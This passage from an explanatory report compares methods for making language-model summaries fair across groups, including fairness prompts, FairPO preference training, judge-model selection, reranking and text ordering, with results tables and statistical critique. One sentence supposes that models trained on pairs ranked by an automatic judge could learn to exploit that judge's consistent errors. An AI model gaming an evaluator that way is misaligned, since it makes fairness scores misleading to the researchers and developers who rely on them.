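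The gap between the two scores arises largely because the original models' average tilt is small compared with the variation from one summary to the next. If the leanings of Llama's summaries follow a bell curve around an average of 1.30, reducing that average to zero would lower EC only from 5.14 to about 5.03. Most of the unfairness in individual summaries has no consistent direction, so a reader who sees only one gains little when the leanings balance out over thousands.

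In the 2024 paper, sentences drawn at random from the Amazon reviews had an EC of 6.2. The best possible choice of sentences scored about 2 and the worst about 25. In the 2025 paper, the original Llama scored 7.95 on such reviews, the prompted version 7.42 and the FairPO version 6.87. Even the FairPO-trained version was no fairer within a summary than random selection, though copied and newly written sentences aren't strictly comparable on this measure and the test sets may differ.

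On the tweets, all three models had better (lower) CP with the prompt than with FairPO. Averaged over the two tweet collections, CP was 0.37 with the prompt and 0.54 with FairPO for Llama, 0.37 and 0.42 for Mistral, and 0.40 and 0.47 for Gemma. FairPO's overall lead in CP comes from the Amazon reviews, where the prompted models scored between 1.16 and 1.92 and the FairPO models between 0.42 and 0.46. Small differences in CP are unreliable, however. The original Llama's CP on the political tweets ranged from 0.26 to 0.87 depending on how the researchers divided the data.

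The comparison favours training in one respect, because FairPO, DPO and OPTune all learned from pairs that the researchers had ranked by EC, which is also one of the two test scores. If the model that judges implication consistently misjudges some cases, the trained models could have learned to exploit those errors, but the prompted models could not. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues note that they know of no data for checking that model's accuracy on reviews or tweets.

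In a human evaluation, three annotators per pair compared 30 pairs of summaries. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the DPO summary fairer in 9. The researchers report a significant difference, but a simple sign test on 18 against 9 gives a p-value of about 0.12. The annotators didn't see any prompted summaries, so the evaluation doesn't show whether people find FairPO's summaries fairer than prompted ones.

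### The loss of quality

The prompt appears to have made the summaries worse in other respects. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text, compared each method's summaries with the original model's. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same. The figures are net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

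| | Fluency | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt | −15 | −19 | −24 |
| Mistral, prompt | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Gemma 2, prompt | −43 | −51 | −51 |
| Llama 3.1, FairPO | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| Mistral, FairPO | +2 | +5 | +9 |
| Gemma 2, FairPO | +11 | +16 | +9 |

A net rate of −51 means that Gemma's prompted summaries lost at least 51% of the comparisons, and 76% if there were no ties. Annotators found a far smaller loss in the Claritin test.

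A small judge model may be unreliable on factuality. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* tested automatic judges on 370 summaries assembled from known points, some of them deliberately false, so the correct ranking was known. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scored the summaries for faithfulness to the source gave the better of two the higher score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on coverage, at 74%. Some of the failures may be ties, since the model scored each summary separately on a short scale, whereas Prometheus 2 compares two summaries directly.

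Random errors by the judge would pull a net win rate towards zero, though, so they can't explain a rate of −51. Gemma's prompted summaries must have differed from the originals in some way that the judge consistently disliked. The results for relevance and factuality were nearly identical, which suggests one conspicuous fault more than several separate ones. The summaries may have included remarks about their own fairness, as some of Llama 2's did in 2023, or repeated percentages from the prompt. They may also have been longer or shorter than the originals.

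The 2025 paper doesn't settle this, because it includes neither the fairness prompt nor any summary written with it. It also doesn't say whether the models could see which group each text belonged to. A prompt that listed proportions without group labels would have the same main defect as the Claritin instruction, and a model's attempt to follow it might well damage the text. The safest reading is that this prompt harmed the output of two of three small models. Reading a few dozen of the summaries would show whether the harm came from the request for fairness itself or from a poorly designed prompt.

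### Choosing among several summaries

A developer can also generate several summaries without changing the prompt and keep the fairest. Selection uses the chance variation that an instruction can't remove. In the earlier example of ten randomly chosen statements, half of the summaries were unfair when the source was split 80 to 20. If a program generated three independent summaries and could recognise a fair one, it would fail only when all three were unfair, or 12.5% of the time. FairGPT's repeated attempts work on the same principle.

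The hard part is recognising the fair summary. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues gave this task to a language model. For each news event, the largest model in a family compared the summaries by all the family's models, two at a time, and the summary with the most votes won. The judging model's instructions list five criteria that correspond to the study's five scores, and include an example of a good and a bad summary.

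The effects of selection differed by model family. It narrowed Llama 3's equality gap and left its other scores about the same. It hardly changed Qwen 2.5's scores. It brought Gemma 3's summaries closer to the source's proportions but made most of its other scores worse. The researchers suspect that Gemma's judge, with 27 billion parameters, was less able to follow the instructions than the judges with 70 and 72 billion.

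The instructions may be part of the problem, because they ask for fair coverage of all viewpoints and also for emphasis that matches the source, which can conflict. The judge was given the articles but not their publishers' leanings. It also judged its own summaries along with the others, so it may have favoured its own. The scores for political balance come from the doubtful classifier discussed earlier, so they might not improve even when the judge picks a fairer summary.

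*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* tested selection on a narrower task, with more success. Llama 3.1 8B received left-leaning and right-leaning texts on a topic and had to summarise only one side in a sentence. In reranking, the model writes nine summaries, a second model scores them for coverage and faithfulness, and the program keeps the best. The researchers compared this with two elaborate forms of prompting. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own summary three times. In Debate, three copies of the model revise their summaries in response to one another over three rounds.

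Human annotators marked the key points in the texts and in the summaries. The averages per summary were as follows.

| Method | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.76 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and preference tuning | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

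Reranking added a fifth of a point per summary over the plain prompt, and further training on the reranked summaries added about the same amount again. The published averages are consistent with 68 summaries per method. If that is the sample size, the gain over the plain prompt is about 1.3 standard errors for reranking alone and about 2.5 with the further training, by the rough calculation used above.

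More computation didn't solve the prompting methods' problems with faithfulness. With up to 18 rounds of Self-Refine, automatic coverage scores kept improving but faithfulness scores did not. Debate with nine copies scored slightly higher on coverage than the trained model did when picking from three summaries, but never higher on faithfulness. None of these prompts includes an instruction to be fair, so the experiment is better evidence about self-correction in general than about fairness instructions. It also measures how well a summary represents one side, and selecting for balance between sides would require a different score.

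### The order of the texts

Shuffling the source texts is easy, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Olabisi and Agrawal found that when tweets are arranged by dialect group, summarisers favour the tweets that come first. Huang and colleagues put a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first and compared the result with a random order. Across 13 models and five scores, none of the 195 comparisons showed a significant difference.

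If order had no effect, about ten of 195 independent tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, but none did. These tests share data, so the expected number could easily be lower, but the absence of even one pass suggests that the tests were too conservative. One likely reason is that the researchers used an ordinary t-test, which, unless it is paired by event, lets differences between events obscure differences between orders. The two studies can also both be right, because the news study had about four articles per event and fixed only which came first, whereas sorting dozens of tweets by group can push a whole group to the end.

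### What each method requires

| Method | Labels for each text | Training data | Access to the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness instruction | No | None | Prompt only | None |
| Quota in the prompt | No, but the totals | None | Prompt only | None |
| FairGPT | Yes | None | Prompt only | Repeated attempts |
| FairExtract | Yes | None | A model that turns text into vectors | Clustering |
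| Selection by a judge model | No | None | Prompt only, but for several models | 4 or 5 summaries and 6 to 10 comparisons |
| Reranking | Texts sorted by side | None | Prompt only, for two models | 9 summaries and their scores |
| FairPO | During training only | 1,000 source sets per collection | The model's weights | Training on one graphics processor |

Labels are easier to get for some groups than for others. A shop has a star rating for every review, and a news service knows which outlet published each article, so both could use these labels to apply a quota or to check summaries before publishing them. Hardly anyone has reliable labels for the gender or dialect of people who write posts, and guessing these traits would raise objections.

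With FairPO, the developer does this work instead of the reader. The trained model needs no labels, figures or special prompt, and it writes one summary with the usual amount of computation. But the developer has to decide in advance which groups matter. Li and colleagues trained for fairness within one kind of text at a time and left training across several kinds to future work. They also didn't give the fairness prompt to the trained models, so it is unknown whether the gains from training and prompting add up.
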